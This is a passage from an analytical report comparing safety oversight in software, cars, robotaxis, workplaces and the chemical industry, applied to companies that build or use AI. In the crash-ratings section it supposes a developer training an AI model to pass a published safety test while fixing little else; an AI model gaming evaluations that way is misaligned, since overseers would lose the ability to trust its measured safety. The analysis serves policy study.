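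Rafique and Mišić found that both the gain in quality and the loss of productivity were much larger in industrial studies than in academic ones. So companies may well have to accept slower initial development to get better software. Whether they recover the time depends on how long the avoided defects would have taken to fix. Suppose a project would take 1,000 hours and leave 50 defects. If testing adds 25 percent to the time and prevents 60 percent of the defects, the team spends 250 extra hours to avoid 30 defects. It saves time overall only if the average defect would have taken more than eight hours and 20 minutes to fix.

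### What a late defect costs

Advocates of early testing usually argue that defects take far longer to fix when they are found late. A popular chart puts the relative cost of fixing a defect at 1 during design, 6.5 during coding, 15 during testing and up to 100 after release. The figures are usually attributed to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". The Register reported in 2021 that Laurent Bossavit, a software consultant, had traced them through a 1987 textbook to course notes from 1981. The institute was an internal training programme at IBM, and nobody has produced the data behind the figures.

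The engineer Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) is a better source for the general idea that late fixes cost more. In figures he collected from several large projects of the 1970s, the cost of a fix rose by as much as 100 times between the start of a project and its use by customers. In two smaller projects, it rose only four to six times. A late fix on a large system of that period could mean rewriting specifications, retesting everything and shipping new tapes.

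Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2017), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tested the claim that issues take much more effort to resolve the longer they are left, using records from 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. They found that issues resolved in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort than those resolved soon after they were introduced. They suggest that the steep rise in effort may be a relic that now holds only for certain kinds of projects, and warn that methods for removing defects sooner therefore have no guaranteed return.

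The projects studied all used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with frequent inspections, so the effort of fixing a defect may still rise steeply with delay for less disciplined teams. The study also measured only the effort of the people making the fix, which leaves out the damage a defect does while the software is in use. A retailer that overpays 100,000 refunds loses the money however quickly its programmer corrects the code. Preventing such damage is the best economic argument for early checks, and saving programmers' time is a smaller part of the case than the famous chart of repair costs implies.

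That damage appears to fall largely on other people, according to an old estimate from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002) estimated that poor software testing cost the American economy $59.5 billion a year, or about 0.6 percent of national output. Software users bore $38.3 billion of that, nearly two-thirds, and the companies that made the software bore the rest. Better testing could feasibly have saved $22.2 billion of the total.

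The institute's contractor surveyed only two sectors, financial services and the makers of cars and aircraft, estimated their costs at $5.1 billion, and extrapolated to the whole economy. The result is more than two decades old and predates most of the controls described here, so it is not a current figure. The division of the costs is more interesting than the total because it suggests that software makers bear about a third of the cost of their defects. As in the accident model, they therefore have good reason to do some testing, but not enough reason to do as much as is needed.

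### What carries over to AI

For ordinary software, checks most plausibly speed up delivery when they are automated, finish within minutes, apply to small changes and are controlled by the team that writes the code. Approval slows delivery when it depends on outsiders who meet on a schedule and review every change the same way. A company that adopts AI can do much of its oversight the faster way. For example, the retailer can automatically rerun its few thousand test conversations whenever the developer updates the model, try the new version on 1 percent of shoppers, and switch back if refunds jump.

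An automated test needs a right answer to compare with. A returned coat has one correct refund, but an angry customer's message has thousands of acceptable replies and many more unacceptable ones that nobody anticipated. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. A retailer can have people or another AI model grade an AI agent's replies, but people are slow and the model makes mistakes too. The agent may also answer the same question differently the next time, so passing a test once is weaker evidence than it would be for refund code.

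Rare failures are especially hard to find by testing. If an agent leaks an address once in 10,000 conversations, the retailer needs about 30,000 test conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a leak. A staged release to 1 percent of shoppers would take a very long time to reveal the problem. The odds are worse when someone is trying to make the agent fail, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it every time.

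The agent's faults are also harder to repair. A programmer who finds the double refund can correct one line and add a test that will catch the fault if it returns. The retailer can't correct its rented model this way. It can change the agent's instructions, add a filter or remove the agent's access to addresses, but it then has to check that the change hasn't broken something else.

Releasing software fast and repairing it fast makes sense when a failure is visible, does little damage and is reversible. The biggest difference for frontier developers is that they can't reverse some failures. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) people have already downloaded, or undo an attack that the model helped someone carry out.

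DORA counts a release as failed when the team has to step in and repair it. If a model competently helps a stranger break into a hospital's computers, the team has nothing to repair, so DORA's measures would not record the attack. A developer could match the elite group on every measure while its models did serious harm to people who never used them. Its engineers have deadlines to meet and no customers complaining, so an outside reviewer may be the only person with a reason to look for such harm. DORA's finding that outside approval doesn't reduce failed releases doesn't apply to that kind of review, because DORA's count of failed releases excludes the harm the review is meant to prevent.

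## Car safety from seat belts to driverless taxis

Cars are a better precedent than ordinary software for rare and serious AI failures, because a carmaker can sell a dangerous design for years before crash records show the danger, while a software team usually hears about a bad release within hours. Carmakers have also sold safety in most of the ways that people now propose for AI: as an optional extra, with published test scores, under a voluntary pledge and under law. These arrangements arrived at different times, so we can ask what each one changed.

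The comparison applies mainly to AI developers, which, like carmakers, design a product that millions of people use. But it probably overstates how much the market will reward AI safety, because a seat belt protects the person who pays for it, while many safeguards on a frontier model protect strangers.

### Ford's 1956 campaign

The American car industry's saying that safety doesn't sell goes back to Ford's 1956 models. Ford had studied crash injuries since 1951, and Robert McNamara, the vice-president who ran its Ford Division, built a sales campaign around the results. Every car came with stronger door latches, a safer mirror and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly on impact, while lap belts and dashboard padding were optional extras. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it for safety ads.

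Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, argues that the saying gets the episode wrong. By Ford's count, one in seven buyers ordered belts in the first year, though Ronan's report also gives a figure of 11.2 percent. McNamara told Congress that buckle makers used to supplying 50 a month had to supply 1,000 a day, and that Ford ran short. Buyers ordered padding on 45 percent of cars, compared with 4 percent for power steering in its first year, but padding was easier to sell because it cost only $16. The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design* (1956), a museum record, lists belts as a $9 option, while Ronan puts the price of a front-seat pair, including fitting, at about $30.

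Ford's management nevertheless told its publicity staff in late January 1956 to play safety down, and by late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned it. Executives gave falling sales as the reason, but 1956 was a poor year for the whole industry, and Chevrolet had a restyled car while Ford's had hardly changed. Ralph Nader, the safety campaigner, later wrote that General Motors executives had also pressed Ford to stop because they feared talk of crashes would put people off driving.

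Ford's share of new registrations fell from 30.9 percent in 1954 to 27.6 percent in 1955, then rose slightly to 28.4 percent in 1956, the year of the campaign. General Motors held 50.8 percent in both 1955 and 1956. Registrations are the best guide because Ronan's other sales figures conflict. He reports that factory sales fell 25.5 percent at Ford and 26.6 percent across the industry, but his unit totals imply an industry fall of only about 15 percent.

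Buyers clearly didn't reject safety, but it is harder to tell whether the campaign won Ford any customers. A gain of one percentage point in market share would have meant about 60,000 more cars sold, an excellent return on some $7 million of advertising. Yet Ford's share had moved by more than three points the year before, with no safety campaign, so a one-point effect would have been undetectable. Some Ford officials believed that the campaign sold about 200,000 more cars than expected, but nobody can check that without knowing how the same car would have sold without the campaign. In 1957 Ford kept the safety equipment but returned to advertising styling, and its share rose to 30.4 percent. That rise is no better evidence that safety had been holding sales down. Ford could have learned more by advertising safety in some cities and styling in others.

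The story that Ford's safety campaign failed with buyers persisted despite the sales figures. Time's *The Belts Have Fastened*, written in the early 1960s, still recounts that Ford gave up on seat belts because the public did not respond, though belt sales had by then tripled in two years without any federal requirement. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* finds little evidence of a disastrous effect on sales and says Ford neither gained nor lost ground against Chevrolet.

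Even if belts did attract buyers, Ford couldn't have kept that advantage to itself. General Motors had said it would not offer belts, but it changed its mind within months. Buyers also had no way to tell a good belt from a bad one. When Consumers Union tested 39 brands in early 1956, two-thirds failed, including belts that dealers offered as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. The carmakers' association, which General Motors dominated, had opposed a common standard for belts. Like Akerlof's honest used-car seller, a company that paid for strong belts therefore couldn't expect buyers to pay more for them.

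### Airbags, first refused and then advertised

A seat belt protects only people who fasten it, and Arnould and Grabowski (1981) noted in *Auto Safety Regulation* that fewer than 20 percent of car occupants did so. Regulators therefore turned to airbags and automatic belts, which are called "passive" restraints because they work without any action by the occupant.

General Motors sold airbags as an option on some large cars from 1974 to 1976. *Automaker Response to Passive Restraint Regulation* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) reports that the company first promised more than a million cars with airbags, cut that to 150,000 and sold a little over 10,000. It cites a *Wall Street Journal* survey from the time, which found that many dealers knew little about airbags, rarely mentioned them and often talked buyers out of them. General Motors replied that it had supplied dealers with a film,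 advertised in the 20 largest markets and charged less than the airbags cost to make. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983) concluded that a seller would first have to ease the fears and doubts that let customers dismiss airbags as poor value.

Buyers had some financial reason to hesitate over airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimated that a full front airbag would add $364 to the lifetime cost of a car and save its owner only $76 to $158 in insurance premiums. Yet NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) estimated that airbags in every car would prevent about 4,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. If Americans bought ten million cars a year, airbags would cost between $400,000 and $830,000 per death prevented, without counting the injuries prevented. For a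 single buyer, the chance that the car's airbag would ever save a life was between 1 in 1,100 and 1 in 2,300. Most people find it hard to put a value on such a small chance. In a 1983 survey for General Motors, support for requiring airbags fell from 51 percent at a price of $100 to 19 percent at $500.

Familiarity seems to have made people more willing to accept airbags. In the company's surveys from 1976 and 1977, 20 percent of people with large cars said they wouldn't have an airbag in their next car even if it were free. Only 4 percent of those whose large cars already had airbags said the same, though many of them had presumably liked the idea from the start.

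In January 1977, General Motors agreed to build 300,000 cars with airbags and Ford 140,000 under a voluntary programme. The companies dropped the programme five months later, after a new transportation secretary ordered passive restraints for all cars. His successors delayed that order and then withdrew it. A new rule in 1984 phased in passive restraints from the 1987 model year.

Carmakers then changed their minds about what would sell. Lee Iacocca had fought airbag rules as president of Ford, but as head of Chrysler he announced in 1988 that every new Chrysler car would have a driver's airbag by 1990. He appeared in television advertisements with people who had survived crashes. Abeles and colleagues say Chrysler and Mercedes, the other pioneer, gained a "halo" that helped the rest of their marketing. The advantage was short-lived, as driver's airbags went from about 100,000 new cars in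 1987 to more than eight million in 1995, over 90 percent of the market.

*Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (Mannering and Winston, 1995) attributes this growth to demand. It finds that buyers became more willing to pay for airbags as they heard about real crashes from friends and the media, and concludes that the market generally worked efficiently. Sales by type of restraint partly support this. Carmakers could satisfy the 1984 rule with automatic belts, which NHTSA had estimated would cost about $40, and in 1990 they mostly did. By 1993 they were selling twice as many cars with driver's airbags as with automatic belts, but a 1991 law had already made it clear that airbags would become compulsory.

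But these buyers were choosing between two kinds of protection after the government had ruled out cars with neither. The 1984 rule also favored airbags by counting each car that had them as one and a half cars during the phase-in. Earlier, when buyers could still decline all protection, General Motors sold 10,000 airbags in three years. The technology and the advertising had improved since then, so the rule wasn't the only reason buyers changed their minds, but it probably gave them much of the experience that persuaded them.

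### What the federal standards cost and saved

The first federal safety standards for cars took effect on 1 January 1968. NHTSA's contractors estimate what the standards cost by taking sample vehicles apart, pricing each component and adding a markup. *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons 2024) uses this method to estimate that equipment linked to the standards added $2,428 to the average model-year 2019 passenger car, or 9.2 percent of its price. It attributes $1,604 of that to the standards and $824 to carmakers' voluntary decisions.

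Simons separates voluntary costs from those caused by regulation by assuming that the share of cars with a device just before NHTSA proposed to require it would never have grown without the rule. He therefore counts most of the $402 cost of antilock brakes as voluntary, but all of the $365 cost of front airbags as an effect of regulation. If Mannering and Winston are right about demand, carmakers would eventually have fitted many of those airbags anyway.

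*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) uses the same division to compare costs and benefits for cars and light trucks from 1968 to 2019, in 2019 dollars. The benefits include a dollar value for lives and health.

| Equipment | Cost | Benefits | Benefits per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted voluntarily | $464 billion | $6.4 trillion | $14 |
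| Attributed to the standards | $586 billion | $10.9 trillion | $19 |

The extra equipment that the law required returned about $19 to society for each dollar spent, more than the equipment carmakers fitted voluntarily. Without any value for lost quality of life, it still returned nearly $4. If carmakers had already been fitting everything worth its cost to society, the required equipment should have returned less than a dollar. Some of the benefit depends on people wearing seat belts, which became far more common over the period, and NHTSA is evaluating its own rules. Still, the estimate would have to be far too high for the market alone to have produced enough safety.

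NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths by 2019. That total appears to include equipment that carmakers installed voluntarily, which accounts for 37 percent of the benefits in the cost study. NHTSA therefore probably overstates the effect of regulation, though that effect is still very large.

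The airbag requirement seems to have done carmakers little harm. Abeles and colleagues find that it had a negligible effect on how many cars people bought and which kinds. Since every company had to fit airbags, none lost customers to a rival that left them out.

### Crash ratings

Published safety ratings let buyers compare cars without banning any of them. NHTSA's *How Vehicle Safety Has Improved Over the Decades* dates the federal crash-test programme to 1979 and its five-star scale to 1993. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, publishes its own ratings.

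In 1994, Charles Kahane of NHTSA studied real head-on collisions and found that a belted driver in a car with a good crash-test score was about 20 to 25 percent less likely to die than one in a car with a poor score. Ratings also let a careful carmaker prove its safety claims before anyone crashes, which Ford could not do in 1956.

Carmakers respond quickly to safety ratings, but they sometimes improve only what is tested. In 2012 the Institute began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle, and many carmakers strengthened their designs. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had all earned the top rating on the driver's side. Only one protected the passenger equally well. The Institute began rating the passenger's side the following year. A developer that trains an AI model to pass a published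 safety test could similarly fix the behavior the test measures and little else.

Ratings also tend to cover what buyers want to know. For decades, the American star ratings measured how well a car protected the people inside it but not the pedestrians it might hit, and drivers who chose a car for its five stars had no reason to notice the omission.

### The pledge on automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver hasn't reacted. In March 2016, NHTSA and the Institute announced that 20 carmakers, which together held more than 99 percent of the American market, had promised to make it standard on nearly all their cars and lighter trucks by the production year starting in September 2022. NHTSA had still not proposed a rule in January 2021, the reason Simons gives for leaving the technology out of his cost estimates.

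The Institute reported in December 2023 that all 20 carmakers had met the pledge's target of fitting automatic braking to 95 percent of their vehicles. It has also found that cars with the system have about half as many front-to-rear crashes as cars without it. The carmakers' compliance was unusually good for a voluntary commitment, and the design of the pledge helped. It had a deadline and a specific target, and the Institute and NHTSA published each company's progress every year. The Institute had also begun to require automatic braking for its top safety awards, so carmakers had a commercial reason to fit it even without the pledge.

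The pass mark was low, though. A car heading for a stationary vehicle at 25 miles per hour could pass even if it only slowed to 15 before hitting it. When the motoring association AAA tested four popular models in 2022, the cars avoided a collision in 17 of 20 runs at 30 miles per hour, but only 6 of 20 at 40. The rule NHTSA eventually issued in 2024 is much stricter.

| | 2016 pledge | 2024 federal rule |
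|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Production year from September 2022 | September 2029 for most carmakers |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Brake for them by day and by night |
| Company that fails | Bad publicity | Recalls and fines |

NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives a year and cost about $23 per vehicle. In January 2025 the carmakers' trade association asked a federal appeals court to overturn it, arguing that the stopping requirements were not practicable with available technology. No carmaker has yet had to comply. The industry acted years before the regulator on a modest standard it had helped to set, but went to court over a more demanding one. Of the rule's requirements, the pedestrian one benefits car buyers least.

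### Drivers who trade safety for speed

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously. On his account, fewer occupants died but more pedestrians did. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire airbags and antilock brakes, but that these devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. This suggests that drivers used the extra safety to make faster trips.

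Other evidence suggests that drivers do not fully offset the benefit of safety devices by driving less carefully. In a 2003 study of state seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that higher belt use reduced deaths among occupants, with no significant sign of more danger to anyone else. Drivers can also offset only the protection they notice, and few people drive faster because their car has a collapsible steering column. The official estimates of lives saved would be hard to explain if offsetting were complete, though it may well cancel part of the benefit of some devices.

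For a company that uses AI, some offsetting is the purpose of investing in oversight. The retailer that monitors its refund agent so that staff can check fewer refunds is also trading safety for speed, so it can profit from better oversight without making its customers any safer.

### Cruise and Waymo

A driverless taxi company combines the roles of carmaker and AI developer. It builds the driving system and operates the cars, which can injure people who never chose to ride in them.

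On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The way Cruise dealt with regulators damaged it more than the collisions did. It did not cause the first, and it might have survived the second. Three weeks after the collisions, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. The department said Cruise had not shown it the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, sometimes over a faulty internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging though they knew about it. The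 firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide and its chief executive resigned. The company later paid about $2.1 million in penalties to a state commission, NHTSA and the Justice Department, and admitted submitting a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024.

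The fines hurt Cruise far less than losing permission to operate and giving a rival more than a year to expand. Safety was probably not the only reason for the closure, because Cruise had lost billions of dollars a year even before the crash, and General Motors cited the cost of expansion and growing competition. Still, the case clearly shows how much a company can lose by hiding a failure from an authority that can shut it down.

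The rival was Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo gave about 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 and now gives more than half a million, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). It also reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo chose the human benchmark, and the exact percentage depends on how its analysts adjusted for the many minor human crashes that are never reported to police, but reasonable adjustments are unlikely to remove so large a gap. Deaths are too rare for a precise comparison. At the national rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause only three or four over that distance.

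Waymo's record makes it plausible that safety helped it grow. But passengers also care about price, waiting time and comfort, and they had fewer alternatives after Cruise left. The growth figures can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

A good average safety record did not protect Waymo from its regulator either. In November 2026 several of its cars drove into a closed freeway construction zone, and one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo said there had been no crashes or injuries, but it suspended driverless freeway trips nationwide for the second time that year. It continued to operate on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no remedy yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The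 Same Day* (2026).

Waymo thus lost part of its business over a fault that, by its own account, had injured no one. A driverless taxi company has a much stronger business reason to prevent rare failures than Ford had in 1956, when a buyer's death for lack of a seat belt cost the company almost nothing. This is because the state can withdraw the taxi company's permit, and its mistakes happen in public, where police and passers-by can film them. A frontier developer whose model helps a stranger plan a crime usually has no such permit to lose, and the mistake usually happens out of public view.

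## Randomized and matched studies from other industries

We can't tell from the history of car safety how carmakers would have fared without each new rule, but in other industries researchers have compared firms that came under some form of oversight with similar firms that did not. None of these studies involved AI. The studies of workplace inspections and certificates are most relevant to companies that adopt AI, which mostly oversee their own operations. Chemical plants and medical devices are more like frontier models, because their failures can injure people who had no say in how the company managed the risk.

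### Random safety inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random and inspected them. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 that had not had a random inspection. Each comparison firm was in the same industry and region, and had a similar number of employees.

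Choosing inspection sites at random matters because inspectors usually visit after an accident or a complaint. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so an inspector who arrives at the peak gets credit for the decline. A retailer that buys monitoring software after its refund agent has a terrible month could likewise wrongly credit the software for the improvement that follows.

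Inspectors often order firms to keep better injury logs, so recorded injuries can rise while real ones fall. Levine and colleagues therefore counted injuries using workers' compensation claims instead. A company that starts logging its AI agent's errors should likewise expect the count to jump, because it will discover errors the agent was already making.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
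|---|---|---|
| Injuries | −9.4% | −17.7% to −2.1% |
| Cost of injuries | −26% | −51.3% to −8.3% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

Inspected firms were also slightly less likely to go out of business by 2006 (4.4 percent, compared with 5.6 percent), but the difference is only about five firms and could easily be due to chance.

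The inspections clearly made workers safer, but it is harder to tell whether they made the firms money. Workers' compensation cost these firms an average of $25,253 a year, so a 26 percent reduction is worth about $6,600 a year to a firm and its insurer, or $33,000 over five years. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) put the five-year saving at $98,000 to $197,000 by adding $2 to $5 of indirect costs, such as lost production, to each dollar of compensation. That multiplier comes from an insurer's survey of executives, so at least two-thirds of Levine's total depends on their estimates.

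The study did not measure what firms spent on fixing hazards. If that spending had hurt them badly, it should have shown up in sales or closures, and it didn't. But the interval for sales includes an average loss of 8 percent, which would be many times larger than a saving of $6,600.

Reviewers at the US Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as moderate rather than high. Cal/OSHA chose firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it chose from and had to find their own comparison group.

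### The federal lottery

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme for which they did have the lists. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) held lotteries among workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the study, covers 13,251 workplaces that took part between 2001 and 2010.

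Workplaces randomly selected for inspection had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work in the year of the inspection and the next three years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, so this evidence is only suggestive. Sales, employment and survival did not change significantly.

The 3 percent understates the effect of an inspection, because the lottery changed whether a workplace was inspected in only about half of cases. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports that by the fourth year after a lottery, inspectors had visited 78 percent of the chosen workplaces and 28 percent of the rest. The paper estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 percent.

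Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending its inspectors where a statistical model predicted the greatest benefit. This is another reason for organizations adopting AI to focus their reviews on the riskiest uses.

The closest AI equivalent of these inspections would be an unannounced audit by an authority that can impose fines. The results are weaker evidence about oversight that a company designs and buys for itself. They probably also overstate the savings a frontier developer could expect, because American employers pay for many workplace injuries through compensation insurance, while a developer pays nothing comparable for most harm its models do to strangers.

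### Cheap hazards and expensive ones

Some firms can gain and others lose even when the average effect is near zero. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, matched about 3,600 plants that OSHA fined after a surprise inspection with 3,600 similar plants that it inspected but did not fine. It was the first inspection for every plant.

Compared with unfined plants, plants with fines below $100 per worker became about 0.5 percentage points less likely to close in any given year, a large drop when only 1 percent of plants close each year. Their employment also briefly rose by almost 5 percent. Plants with higher fines became about 0.7 percentage points more likely to close.

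The fines average about $5,000, which is too little to explain this. Watson's explanation is that OSHA sets low fines for hazards that are cheap to fix and high fines for expensive ones. Firms can protect workers from lead largely by washing contaminated clothes, and fines for lead average $12 per worker. Methylene chloride, a solvent, requires air filtration systems that cost $4,000 to $9,000 each, along with monitoring and medical checks, and fines average $6,500 per worker. An inspection may save money for a plant that had overlooked washing clothes, but probably not for one that has to install air filters.

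For a retailer, the equivalent of the laundry problem might be a refund agent with access to customer records it never uses. Removing that access costs almost nothing and prevents leaks. For a frontier developer, the equivalent of the air filter might be a safeguard that slows down every request to stop a few criminals from attacking other people.

Watson's estimates are imprecise. The reduction in closures after low fines narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the increase after high fines misses it by more. OSHA also doesn't impose fines at random, so a plant with serious violations may have been badly run and already in trouble, though Watson found no sign of this in the plants' earlier records. Still, the theory fits the lottery results well. If some forced improvements earn back their cost and others don't, the average effect on business could easily be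 close to zero.

### Who seeks a certificate

Certification is more like the AI governance that consultancies sell, because companies choose to pay for it. ISO 9001 is an international standard for managing quality. To get a certificate, a company writes down its procedures, keeps records and convinces an outside auditor that its staff follow the procedures. A similar standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in 2023.

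*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies. It matched each company that adopted ISO 9001 with one that didn't, using earlier sales, payroll, employment, injuries and the riskiness of the work. The adopters were far more likely to survive. In one model in the paper's appendix, they closed at about one-twentieth the rate of the matched companies, or a quarter of the rate at the upper end of the margin of error.

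That difference is too large to be mainly an effect of the certificate, which would have to prevent 19 out of 20 closures. A more likely explanation is that an owner who expects to shut down next year doesn't pay for a quality audit this year. Levine and Toffel checked for this selection effect and found that the two groups had similar credit ratings and payment records. But credit ratings describe a company's past, and the owner may know things about its future that the ratings don't reflect. The same problem would affect any study that matched buyers and non-buyers of AI governance tools on size and industry.

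Javorcik and Sawada followed 234 firms from at least a year before they were certified under the ISO 9000 standards until at least four years afterwards. Larger firms, more profitable firms and exporters were more likely to seek certification. After certification, sales and exports rose quickly relative to a comparison group, while productivity and profits took longer to rise. New procedures take time to improve production, so the early sales gains probably came from buyers who wanted to see a certificate. Some of those buyers presumably left uncertified rivals, which could win them back by getting certified too.

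Researchers disagree more about OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace safety. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) used Danish accident records. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) used American injury data. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied listed American manufacturers.

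| Study | Sample | Before certification | After certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyreborg and colleagues | 805 adopters, 12,297 matched workplaces | Risk of severe accidents already 14% lower (interval 2% to 24%) | 15% lower after three years (interval 3% to 25%) |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | US workplaces, 1995–2016 | Fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces | A further 20% reduction |
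| Lo and colleagues | 211 certified manufacturers | Not the focus of the study | Better safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability |

In Denmark, the whole difference already existed two years before certification. Safer workplaces may have been more likely to apply, or workplaces may have become safer while preparing for the audit. In the second case, certification did help, but a study that measured changes only from the certification date would miss the improvement. Viswanathan and colleagues also found a selection effect, but they found an improvement after certification as well. The two studies covered different countries and used different measures of injury, and neither could separate selection from the effect of certification by assigning certification at random.

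Certified workplaces were safer in both studies, so a buyer can use certification to choose a safe supplier without knowing which study is right, but a manager deciding whether to pay for certification needs to know. Similarly, an AI certificate could help a hospital choose a careful vendor, even if getting it didn't make the vendor more careful.

Some schemes are almost guaranteed to look effective. Members of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs have injury rates far below their industry average, but Levine pointed out in his testimony that firms need a below-average rate to join. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and the methods are useless. Two years later, some will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members will appear to have improved because of the methods, and nobody will count the firms that tried them and didn't qualify.

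### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created a safety programme that companies could join without improving. Public opinion had turned against the industry after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even careful companies suffered from others' accidents. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and over 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

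The association could enforce little, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. One of the association's board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies set their own targets and reported their own progress. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but didn't specify how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. No outsider had to check the reports, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

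King and Lenox compared members with chemical companies outside the association and found that members did not clean up faster and, if anything, improved more slowly. Members were not a random sample of the industry, so this doesn't prove that joining made them worse, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the programme was working. King and Lenox suggest that such a programme can serve as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. If any company can join, membership doesn't help buyers tell them apart, which is the problem Akerlof described in the used-car market.

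The nuclear power industry's own safety body had more leverage. It twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

Responsible Care later became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to Lenox that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a government report said the research directly helped improve Responsible Care, and that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

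That is an informed judgment about programmes in general, and it doesn't show how much outside audits reduced pollution or accidents in this one. A before-and-after comparison wouldn't either. Lenox told the Chronicle that the whole industry was already getting cleaner because of public pressure and more efficient production.

Frontier developers resemble the chemical companies in some important ways. One developer's accident could damage public trust in all of them, and most write their own safety frameworks and judge their own compliance. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry. Each company therefore has reason to want a stricter programme for the others than for itself.

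### Waiting for approval of medical devices

Supporters of AI governance often argue that clear rules let companies move faster. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve high-risk medical devices before anyone can sell them.

Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compares the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device with the companies that followed. The pioneers waited 7.2 months (34 percent) longer for approval, which implies about 28 months instead of 21. Stern estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7 percent to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

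Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device was, but were considerably shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that kind of device. Much of the pioneer's delay therefore seems to come from working out what evidence the regulator wants, rather than from the regulator needing longer to understand new technology. Pioneers and followers may differ in other ways, so the 34 percent figure is less reliable than one from a lottery would be.

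For an AI adopter, this suggests that a review board should write down its questions and the evidence it will accept, so that the second team to propose a refund agent doesn't have to wait for months, even though the first may. Between companies, the same process puts the first one at a disadvantage, because it does the work of teaching the regulator and its competitors benefit.

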